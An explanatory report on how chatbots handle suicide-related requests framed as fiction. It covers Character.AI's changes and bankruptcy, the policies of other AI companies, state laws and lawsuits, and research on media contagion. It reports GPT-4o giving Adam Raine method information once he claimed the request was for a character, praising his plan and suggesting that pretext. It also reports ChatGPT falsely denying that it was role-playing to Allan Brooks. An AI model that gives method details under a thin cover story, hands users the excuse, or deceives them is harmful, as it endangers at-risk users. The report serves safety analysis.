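Reporters at Futurism tested suicide-themed characters and found that the pop-up rarely appeared, even after the reporters had said explicitly and urgently that they were suicidal. Little had changed weeks later. Futurism also found that the site still hosted dozens of these characters, which invited users to role-play their suicidal thoughts. These informal tests can't show how often the pop-up failed across the site, but it should have been most reliable with characters about suicide.

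A pop-up is one of the few safeguards that can work without distinguishing fiction from a sincere disclosure. It can appear in response to either, and a user who doesn't need it loses only a second or two. If Character.AI had shown it whenever someone wrote that they wanted to die, the testers would have seen it constantly.

TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that the company later added a reminder after an hour of chatting and planned controls that would show parents how long their children used the site and which characters they talked to most. By May 2026, its guidelines also described a restricted model for users under 18, with fewer characters, and weekly activity reports for parents, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies. Such a report could have shown Garcia that her son was spending hours with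 one character, but not what they were talking about.

### From open role-play to a structured story

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the ban affected about a tenth of the company's 20 million users. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, said the ban took full effect on 25 November.

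Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with Stories, which it called "a guided way to create and explore fiction" (*Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). A user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the system generate one. The user then steers the plot by making choices at each branch, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. TechRadar's reviewer was offered three options at a time and found this a bit restrictive (*Character.AI launches Stories to keep teens engaged*).

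The restriction makes the format safer. In open role-play, the system had to treat Setzer's wish to "come home" either as dialogue or as a possible sign that he wanted to die. In a structured story, he would have chosen between lines the system had written, so it would not have had to work out whether he meant them. Stories also leaves less room for a relationship like the one Setzer had with a single character over many months.

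The premise is the weak point because a teenager can write it. They could describe their own situation in it and ask for a story about a narrator who wants to die. Character.AI would still have to recognise that premise as risky and control what the system wrote in response, including the options it offered. Even if the system detected the danger, it would have no obvious way to ask the user about it within the story.

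The format prevents some harmful replies but also some disclosures, though Character.AI seems to have made poor use of disclosures in open chat. Juliana Peralta apparently made 55 of them, which allegedly led to no crisis intervention.

The company also promised that Stories would not reuse sensitive content from old chats, but the new format did not convince safety advocates, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025). Nolan wrote in January 2026 that lawyers for the families worried that suddenly losing a character might harm teenagers who had become dependent on it. Character.AI phased out access over about a month, which may have helped some of them.

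Like OpenAI's rules for teenagers, the ban depends on knowing who is a minor. The day after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks.

### What adults can still do

Character.AI kept open-ended chat for adults. In 2026 it also launched short drama series whose characters adult viewers can question and role-play with, according to FeedBagel's *Character.ai launches AI-produced microdramas with interactive chat features for users 18+*.

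Character.AI's community guidelines forbid "promotion, glorification, or encouragement" of suicide and self-harm, with no exception for fiction, as ConductAtlas' *Wellbeing and Self-Harm Content Prohibition* shows. The company's rule on real-world violence, however, allows fictional storytelling, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content*. Under the written rules, then, a user can't excuse a character's encouragement of suicide as fiction.

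But the clause tells users to "be mindful" when they discuss such topics. It does not explain what a character should do when a user seems sincere, or mention method information. If a 26-year-old told a character in love with him that he wanted to come home to her, he would not be promoting or glorifying anything. The problem would be the character's reply, which depends on how the company trained its model.

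JanitorAI, another role-play site, has a more precise rule. It bans content that presents suicide as positive, inevitable or justified, or that includes methods or "actionable details". Its ban on encouraging suicide also covers character dialogue. A writer can follow these rules and still have a character die by suicide. CHAI, a companion app, says its models and real-time safety systems are designed to refuse self-harm content, but doesn't say whether that includes a sad scene.

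Characters that pose as professionals create a related problem. For the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), researchers talked about mental health with five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. A person asking an invented therapist for help may be entirely serious. If the system treats their messages as part of a scene, that repeats the mistake made with Setzer, and it is even less excusable because people would be expected to disclose suicidal thoughts to a therapist.

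### Did the lawsuits cause these changes?

Futurism described the October 2024 safety updates as a response to Garcia's suit, which is very likely right, since the first update came on the same day as the suit.

In the statement that SiliconANGLE quotes, Character.AI attributed its 2025 ban to news reports, questions from regulators, and advice from safety experts and parents, but did not mention the lawsuits. It also said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which suggests that better filters would not have been enough to satisfy them.

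A company facing several lawsuits has an obvious reason not to attribute product changes to them. The regulators' questions also came partly from the litigation. Several states started investigating after the 2024 wrongful death suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The suit therefore probably contributed to the ban indirectly, even if the company's explanation is true. Two senators had also added pressure by announcing a bill on chatbots and minors the day before.

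The settlements came after the ban, so they can't have caused it. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 shows Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Character.AI promised the families that it would keep the ban or change anything for adults.

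### A voluntary ban and a new owner

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company cited high costs and potential litigation liabilities. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's safety measures were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. They wrote that the ban on open-ended chat covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors and does not extend to the Stories feature.

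The attorneys general wanted any buyer to verify users' ages with more than a self-entered birthdate, restrict minors' open-ended chats, provide crisis safeguards, and remove characters that claim to be therapists or doctors. Most of these conditions concern minors, but crisis safeguards could also protect adults. The published summary includes no rule on how a character should respond when a user's line might be sincere.

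A draft contract for the sale of Character.AI left out all nine of the states' conditions on user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Oregon's attorney general then objected to selling the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. He pointed out that children had talked about self-harm and suicide in those chats (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

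On 2 December the company named a buyer for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid more than $32 million. The announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer and that the buyer is committed to maintaining the site's safety standards. It does not specifically promise that the buyer will keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

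Leaving out minors' accounts addresses part of the states' objection. But the attorneys general believe the company classified many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025. The new owner would still receive any minors' accounts misclassified this way, and their users would keep open-ended chat unless the new owner checked their ages again.

### What Anthropic, Google and Meta say

Anthropic's published rules are the most explicit about how signs of risk should limit the changes users can make to a chatbot's behavior. The constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. Alice Carrier made roughly this request when she objected to crisis lines. Anthropic's rule would have ruled out granting it because she had earlier said she wanted to die.

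The constitution also allows a stated reason to make Claude more or less willing to help. Claude may give more latitude to someone who is probably a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes invent such roles. Because Claude usually can't check, Anthropic tells it to imagine everyone who might send the same message and choose the best reply for all of them. This suits novelists' requests because Claude doesn't have to decide whether one person is lying. After a disclosure, the imagined group should include far fewer people who are asking only as writers.

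*Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic added to its Claude app to detect possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide. When it detects either, the app shows a banner with sources of human support, so presenting a conversation as fiction doesn't bypass the safeguard. A novelist writing about suicide sees an unnecessary banner but can keep writing. The banner doesn't block harmful answers, so it would not have been enough in Adam Raine's case.

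Google's guidelines for its Gemini app say that it should not produce instructions for suicide or other self-harm, but that Google considers context when it evaluates replies, including educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. The December 2024 version of Google's separate policy for users bans using its models to facilitate self-harm but allows exceptions on similar grounds. Google probably intended the exceptions for uses such as history lessons and documentaries. Neither document clearly excludes method information from the exceptions, which OpenAI did for weapons in February 2025. They also don't explain what happens when a person with an artistic purpose has also disclosed a plan.

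Meta, like OpenAI, has focused on age. In August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. These measures make a teenager's stated purpose matter less, but they don't help an adult at risk. The August change came three days after the Raines sued OpenAI, but it also followed a Reuters report on Meta's own internal chatbot rules, so there is little reason to attribute it to the suit.

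### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A company may not offer one unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express such thoughts.

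The law has no exception for fiction or study. Read literally, its duty to prevent suicide content would cover a suicide in a novel, much as OpenAI's 2022 guidelines did. But the law requires a protocol and leaves most of the details to the company. A company could reasonably write a protocol that blocks encouragement of suicide and information about methods but allows such a novel, though a court might read the duty more strictly.

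Lawmakers exempted one kind of fictional character, a video game chatbot that can only talk about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. This limit is sensible because the exemption should depend on whether a player could have a real conversation about suicide with the character.

ChatGPT is probably covered too. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, research or technical help, but people also use ChatGPT for companionship, and Adam called it his "primary lifeline". OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT as a companion, but the definition depends on what a system can do.

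Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of crisis referrals they made. That number, like OpenAI's count of its referrals to Adam, won't show what the chatbot said after each referral.

New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025, and requires less. An "AI companion" must have a protocol for detecting and addressing a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

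ChatGPT's legal status is less clear in New York, where the law defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could plausibly claim that exemption, and the families' lawyers could respond by citing GPT-4o's memory and its conversations with Adam.

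If the New York and California laws had both applied on 21 March 2025, they would have affected Adam's exchange about a character in different ways. ChatGPT gave him crisis resources when he asked his more specific question, which may have satisfied New York's referral requirement. New York's law does not directly regulate ChatGPT's next reply, which gave him instructions, although "addressing" suicidal thoughts could be read to require more than a phone number. California's duty to prevent self-harm content does apply to that reply, regardless of his claim about a character.

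The suicide provisions of the California and New York laws protect adults too, unlike OpenAI's and Meta's rules for teenagers. Garcia's suit clearly influenced California's law, since she testified for it. The Raines' suit can't have prompted either state to start legislating, because California's bill dates from January 2025 and New York passed its law that May, three months before the Raines sued.

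### The federal bill and state enforcement

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide. That offence would cover general assistants as well as companions, and the bill has no exception for fiction. But a chatbot that gave instructions for a "character" without encouraging suicide might fall outside the offence, even though such instructions were the worst part of Adam's exchange.

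States can also act without a new chatbot law. Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement filing in *Garcia*. Bot Mutiny reports that Pennsylvania's medical board took action in May over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. That case concerns a chatbot's alleged false claim about its role rather than a user's stated purpose.

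Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 under its consumer protection law and several older legal theories. The complaint retells Adam's story at some length but omits his claim to be building a character. It says ChatGPT "never refused to participate" in his discussions of suicide, whereas his parents' amended complaint says ChatGPT resisted the question until he mentioned the character. It also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test with invented 13-year-olds, but doesn't mention that when ChatGPT refused, the researchers said their requests were for educational purposes. Both omissions make it look as if ChatGPT had no safeguards, when it had safeguards that were easy to get past.

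A user's cover story hardly matters to Florida's main theory. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by saying ChatGPT was safe, and a user's pretext wouldn't make a misleading statement true. Florida also claims that OpenAI had to warn people of dangers even when they used ChatGPT for something other than its intended purpose. If a court accepts that, OpenAI would find it harder to defend itself by pointing to a user's pretext. The complaint includes no proposed rule for stories or research.

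Allan Brooks, whose suit is among the first eight, asked ChatGPT whether the mathematical discovery it was describing to him was real or just role-play. ChatGPT answered, "No, I'm not role-playing". The discovery was not real, and a correct answer could have ended the fiction.

The legal measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Does a fictional or academic purpose matter? | Does it cover general assistants? | Who enforces it? |
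|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | No exception, but companies write their own protocols | Probably, if they can sustain a relationship | Injured people, through lawsuits |
| New York, AI companion law | Not mentioned; the duty depends on what the user expresses | Doubtful | State attorney general |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | No exception, but the crime concerns encouragement | Yes, for age checks and the ban on encouraging suicide | US attorney general |
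| Florida's consumer protection law, as used against OpenAI | Largely irrelevant to claims about misleading safety statements | Yes, if the court accepts the state's claims | State attorney general |

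## When should a stated purpose count?

A stated purpose should influence how a chatbot helps with the subject of suicide, but it should not get anyone information about methods. Novelists rarely need that information, and a user can easily lie about being a novelist, which a chatbot can't check. It is harder to decide how much a stated purpose should count when users have already said they want to die, or when a reply, such as a goodbye note, can do harm without any practical detail.

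### Five possible rules

The table below applies five rules separately to four people. One is Adam Raine on 21 March 2025. The others are invented: a novelist who has shown no sign of risk, a nurse whose patient has mentioned a method, and a person in hidden distress who asks about suicide for the first time and says the question is for a story.

| Rule | Adam Raine | Novelist | Nurse | Person in hidden distress |
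|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the stated purpose | Method information, as happened | Full help, including method information | Full help on her word alone | Method information |
| Refuse the subject whatever the purpose | No method information, and no conversation about how he felt | No help with the book | No help, even with how to talk to the patient | No method information, and no opening to say more |
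| Discuss the theme but withhold method information from everyone | Help with a character, but no method information | A scene without a procedure | Warning signs and how to ask about them, but no method information | Help with a story, though the distress may go unnoticed |
| Let earlier signs of risk override the purpose | Refusal and concern, if the system still had his messages of 10 March | Full help | Full help | Method information, because there are no earlier signs |
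| Set different rules by age | Refusal, if the system treated him as 16 | Depends on the rule for adults | Depends on the rule for adults | Protection only for a minor whom the system recognises |

People who hide their distress are the hardest to protect. A chatbot could reliably keep method information from them only by refusing the subject or withholding that information from everyone. Such people may be common. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which only 28.7 percent of people who died by suicide had disclosed suicidal intent to a health professional. Some people may be more open with a chatbot, as Adam was, but a rule that relies on earlier disclosures can't protect anyone who has made none.

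Neither side in *Raine* argues that a chatbot should accept every stated purpose. OpenAI makes the general case for trusting users when it says it wants its models to "empower developers and users", but in the same sentence it commits to preventing serious harm.

The Raines and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, defend the strictest approach. Two days after they sued, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they wanted ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when methods come up. The *First Amended Complaint* asks the court to order this and to make ChatGPT respond to questions about methods with "hard-coded refusals" that users can't get around. These demands are narrower than a ban on the subject, because a chatbot could refuse every question about methods and still help with a novel about grief. For adults, then, they come close to withholding method information from everyone, except that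 ChatGPT would also have to end the conversation.

Ending the conversation could also do harm. On 21 March, ending it would have protected Adam from the first list of methods. But when he wrote about his first attempt the next morning, he also mentioned the method, and closing the conversation then would have left him alone. It would have been better to refuse the technical question, urge him to get emergency help and keep talking.

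On paper, OpenAI and the role-play site JanitorAI already withhold method information from everyone. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's May 2026 update both give weight to earlier signs of risk. OpenAI also defends having different rules for different ages. In its principles for teenagers, it puts their safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals" and promises not to condescend to them or treat them as adults.

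These approaches work better together. Withholding method information from everyone protects at-risk users who show no signs of risk. Earlier signs of risk can then determine how the chatbot handles the rest of the conversation, and age can determine whether it offers immersive role-play. Within those limits, the stated purpose still matters a great deal, because a novelist needs a scene, a student needs history and a nurse needs advice about a patient. A user who lies about being a novelist might then get a scene about grief, but not method information.

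The combination also suits a company that publishes its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how AI systems behave. But if a company publishes a rule that accepts certain purposes, users learn what to claim. Disclosing that a chatbot withholds method information does not weaken that safeguard.

The combination's success would depend on two details. The rule on method information has to cover comparisons of how effective methods are, since a rule that blocked only step-by-step instructions would have allowed much of GPT-4o's first answer to Adam. Goodbye notes need their own rule. A novelist may reasonably want a character's goodbye note, but someone who disclosed a plan days earlier should not get a finished one, whatever name it is signed with. Giving both the same answer would fail one of them, so earlier signs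 of risk should override the stated purpose.

A nurse has the best claim to an exception. She may need to know how urgently to treat a patient or what makes a room unsafe, and the same facts could help someone plan a suicide attempt. But she can ask a colleague, a poison centre or her hospital's specialists. If a hospital wants its staff to get such answers from a chatbot, it could provide accounts for people whose jobs it has verified, so that access doesn't depend on a claim anyone can type.

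### What "it's for a story" is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a 90 percent risk becomes odds of 9 to 1:

odds after = odds before × (share of at-risk askers who say it ÷ share of writers who say it)

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose everyone who asks a certain question is either at risk or a writer who is not at risk. If 30 percent of the at-risk askers and 90 percent of the writers would say "it is for a story", an at-risk asker is a third as likely as a writer to say it. The statement therefore divides the odds that the asker is at risk by three.

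| Situation | Risk before the statement | At-risk askers who would say it | Risk after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier signs of risk | 5% | 30% | About 2% |
| Earlier disclosure | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Earlier disclosure, and the chatbot has just suggested the phrase | 90% | 80% | About 89% |

When a user has shown no earlier signs of risk, saying that a request is for a story is real evidence that it is. Of 1,000 such users, 50 are at risk and 950 are writers, and 15 of those at risk and 855 of the writers say the request is for a story. A chatbot that treated all 870 as writers would be wrong about 15. But if it gave them all method information, those 15 people would receive it, and most of the writers could do without it. The low probability of risk justifies helping with the story but not including the method.

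After a disclosure, a person who says the same sentence still has a three in four chance of being at risk. The claim could lower a 90 percent risk to 5 percent only if no more than about one in 190 at-risk people made it. It is very unlikely to be that rare, because it is an obvious thing to say and anyone can say it.

When the chatbot has already described a purpose that will get an answer, a user's claim to have that purpose loses most of its remaining value as evidence. People at risk are then nearly as likely as writers to repeat it, so the probability that the user is at risk falls by only one percentage point. Of the three situations, this one is closest to Adam's exchange of 21 March.

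The real percentages of writers and people at risk are unknown, and the two groups can overlap. Someone who pastes in forty pages of a manuscript has given much better evidence of being a writer than someone who types one sentence, but even a long manuscript doesn't show that the writer is not at risk.

### Does fiction need method information?

When a request moves from what a character feels to what would physically work, it is no longer mainly about the story, even if the user really is writing one. A novelist decides whether a character dies, and readers only have to believe it. Adam asked whether a particular arrangement would be enough, which matters in real life but hardly ever in fiction.

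Accuracy is a legitimate artistic aim, and some writers may object that vagueness about a death is a kind of dishonesty. But a scene can be exact about other things, such as the room, the weather, the unanswered phone and what someone notices first on coming home. Writers who want their work checked for realism can also ask people. Mindframe, an Australian programme that advises on portrayals of suicide, reviews stage and screen scripts and storyboards for free, and encourages productions to work with people who have lived through a suicidal crisis.

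Guidelines for news and entertainment advise against showing suicide methods and recommend encouraging people to seek help, according to *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*. International guidelines for journalists also advise against publishing details of a suicide note or presenting suicide as a solution to problems. A chatbot that wrote scenes without method information would follow a convention that many professional writers already know.

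The evidence behind these guidelines is stronger for news than for fiction. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* that further suicides become more likely when news reports describe a method in detail. They pooled studies from 11 countries and found that news items were about a third more likely to leave out the method after guidelines appeared. Only three of the studies measured suicides, too few to show whether the guidelines saved lives.

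The link is weaker for television. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, cites earlier reviews in which research on televised stories was 82 percent less likely to find imitation than research on newspapers. The "Werther effect", named after Goethe's novel, is a rise in suicides after a portrayal of one. The "Papageno effect" is a fall in suicides after a story in which someone survives a crisis. It is named after a character in *The Magic Flute* who prepares to die and is talked out of it.

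### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Most of the recent evidence about fiction concerns *13 Reasons Why*, a series Netflix released on 31 March 2017 about a 17-year-old girl who records tapes blaming other people for her suicide. It showed her death explicitly and portrayed seeking help as useless. After sustained criticism, Netflix removed the death scene in July 2019 but kept the rest of the series online, so the story evidently worked without it.

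Jeffrey Bridge and his co-authors estimated 195 more suicides than expected among Americans aged 10 to 17 in the nine months after the series was released. The increase was among boys. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, analysed the same data with a different model. Romer objected that boys' suicides had risen just as much in March, before anyone could watch the series, and that a story about a girl should have affected girls most.

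Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that Netflix had shown trailers to young people throughout March, and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. They pointed to a second study by an independent team that had found an increase in both sexes. They also criticised Romer for ignoring the seasonal pattern in suicides.

In the rejoinder *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, Romer (2020) called it implausible that advertising alone had as large an effect as the programme. Google searches about suicide had not noticeably risen before April, and Bridge's team had itself predicted that girls would be particularly affected. Romer concluded that monthly national figures are too crude to support strong claims in either direction.

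Romer has the stronger argument about timing. A trailer might do some harm, but it is unlikely to do as much as thirteen episodes. His position is also less favourable to the series than it sounds, since he wrote in the first paper that it had probably done vulnerable young women more harm than good, although his own estimate for girls was not statistically significant.

Pooled studies leave the effect of fictional portrayals on suicide uncertain. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found 18 percent more suicides after such portrayals, with a margin of 9 to 27 percent. But that figure comes from two studies, both about *13 Reasons Why* and both led by members of the team that pooled them. The review also found signs that studies showing no effect had gone unpublished. *Towards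 the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies of the series and found harms as well as benefits, such as less stigma and more willingness to seek help, but could not establish that the series caused any of them.

An Ontario study in their review counted 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30, but no increase in deaths by the method shown on screen. If the series contributed to those deaths, it apparently did so through its story rather than by teaching viewers a method. For chatbots, the research on the series therefore supports caution about romanticising suicide more than it supports withholding practical detail. The news studies are better evidence for withholding detail.

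A chatbot is also hard to compare with a television programme. Netflix showed everyone the same scene, and viewers could not ask whether the method would work in their own home, whereas GPT-4o answered questions about Adam's own preparations. Its praise for his plan is closer to the harm that critics saw in the series. Withholding method information would have prevented those answers but not the praise.

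A chatbot still doesn't need to make novelists write hopeful endings, since media guidelines are mostly voluntary and some good books about suicide are bleak. It could mention the guidance once and then help with the ending the writer wants.

### What restriction costs

A chatbot that refused every request about suicide could not help with some of the writing that seems to prevent it. *Is the narrative the message?* reports that suicides fell after media stories about people who coped with a crisis and rose after harmful ones. It also discusses a song by the rapper Logic whose title is a crisis line's phone number. Calls to the line increased greatly, and suicides fell in the periods when people talked about the song most. These associations could have other causes.

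Survivors of suicide attempts would lose the most if a past attempt counted against them indefinitely. Someone who wants to write about their own attempt has to mention it, and a system that looks for earlier signs of risk would treat that mention as one. The chatbot would then treat them as a danger to themselves because of the experience they were trying to describe. A disclosure should therefore count for less as time passes, and a survivor's account of recovery should also count as evidence.

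Writers and students would lose far less if a chatbot withheld only method information than if it refused the whole subject. A student writing about Durkheim needs his argument about social ties and how suicide rates differed between groups, but doesn't need a procedure. The free-expression argument is therefore much stronger against banning the theme than against withholding methods. *The Historical Significance of Titicut Follies in Psychiatric Treatment*, written from an anti-censorship perspective, discusses *13 Reasons Why* as a case about the limits of free expression and reports doubts about the show's effect because boys' suicides were already rising before its release. Those doubts are a good reason not to suppress stories, but they don't show that a chatbot should answer technical questions.

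A refusal can also turn away someone in distress who was using a story to raise the subject. Parents may be especially cautious about disclosing self-harm, since McCabe, Bergen and colleagues note that some patients hide it for fear of losing their children.

Reading a user's history for signs of risk reduces privacy, because the company must keep some record of what people said at their worst moments. People who know about the record may say less. The system can also mistake a suicidal narrator's words for the novelist's own. Withholding method information from everyone reduces these problems, because the system then needs the history only to decide how gently to proceed and whether to ask a question. A false alarm would mean an unnecessary question, and the novelist could carry on working.

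The most common objection to any restriction is that the information is available elsewhere. That is true, and people look for it. In the 19 days after *13 Reasons Why* appeared, Google searches including the word "suicide" were 19 percent above the expected level, according to a study cited by Guinovart and colleagues. Searches for ways to die and for crisis lines both increased.

But a chatbot can inspect a photograph, answer follow-up questions and tell a person that their own arrangement could work, which a page of search results can't do. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) point out in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* that suicidal thoughts can change quickly. An obstacle that a determined person could get past may therefore still protect someone for the hour in which they would have acted. The objection is strongest for general facts that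 any encyclopedia contains and weakest for advice fitted to one person's circumstances.

### How to ask without supplying the answer

A chatbot could ask the user directly instead of guessing. Clinicians do this, and research on how they ask suggests that the wording can make the answer almost useless.

The 2017 study examined 83 exchanges in which British psychiatrists asked outpatients about suicidal thoughts. Three-quarters of the questions implied that the answer should be no, as in "No thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients were significantly more likely to deny such thoughts when asked this way. After a denial, the psychiatrist moved to another subject.

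The later study recorded 46 assessments in an English emergency department, all of patients who had come because of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Only 8 percent disclosed self-harm when the question invited "no", compared with 65 percent when it invited "yes", although the paper's own counts for the second group, 12 of 20, give 60 percent. Small words had this effect. For example, "any" in "Do you have any plans?" invites a denial because the word belongs in negative sentences. The difference in disclosure is very large, but it may not be due to the wording alone, because the samples were small and the clinicians chose their own wording.

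The calculation used for the claim about a story also works with these rates. Suppose the rates held for at-risk chatbot users, that users who weren't at risk never said "yes", and that an earlier disclosure had put the risk at 90 percent. A "no" to a question that invited "no" would leave the risk at about 89 percent, as small a change as when the chatbot had suggested the purpose. A "no" to a question that invited "yes" would lower it to about 76 percent. Even a "no" to a well-worded question can't justify giving method information to someone who has disclosed a plan.

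GPT-4o offered Adam realistic detail if he had one reason for asking and only sympathy if he had the other, so the offer worked like a badly worded question. Clinicians in the emergency department study sometimes created a comparable problem by asking about self-harm in the same sentence as going home, which showed patients who wanted to leave what they needed to say.

A chatbot can remove one reason to lie about suicidal thoughts by saying, before it asks about them, that it doesn't give method details to anyone. It might write, "I can help with this chapter, but I leave out method details for everyone. Are you having thoughts of suicide yourself?" Asking "This is just for a story, right?" would be much worse, because it supplies the excuse and the user only has to agree.

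A chatbot could also ask open questions, such as what made the person think of this story today. Patients in the emergency department gave fuller and more ambivalent answers to questions that began with "what", "when" or "how". The chatbot should not ask for a promise to stay safe, since patients struggled to predict what they would do. It should also accept an answer that is neither yes nor no, such as that the narrator is "sort of me", because that is more useful than either. About a quarter of the outpatients responded with a story about their lives, and the psychiatrists tended to press them for a yes or no.

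Writers would soon tire of the question if a chatbot asked it with every scene. The chatbot could reserve it for users who have shown signs of risk and for requests that shift from the story to what would work in reality. If a user who disclosed a plan last week now answers no, the chatbot can keep helping with the chapter but leave out the method, and ask again if "he" in the draft becomes "I".
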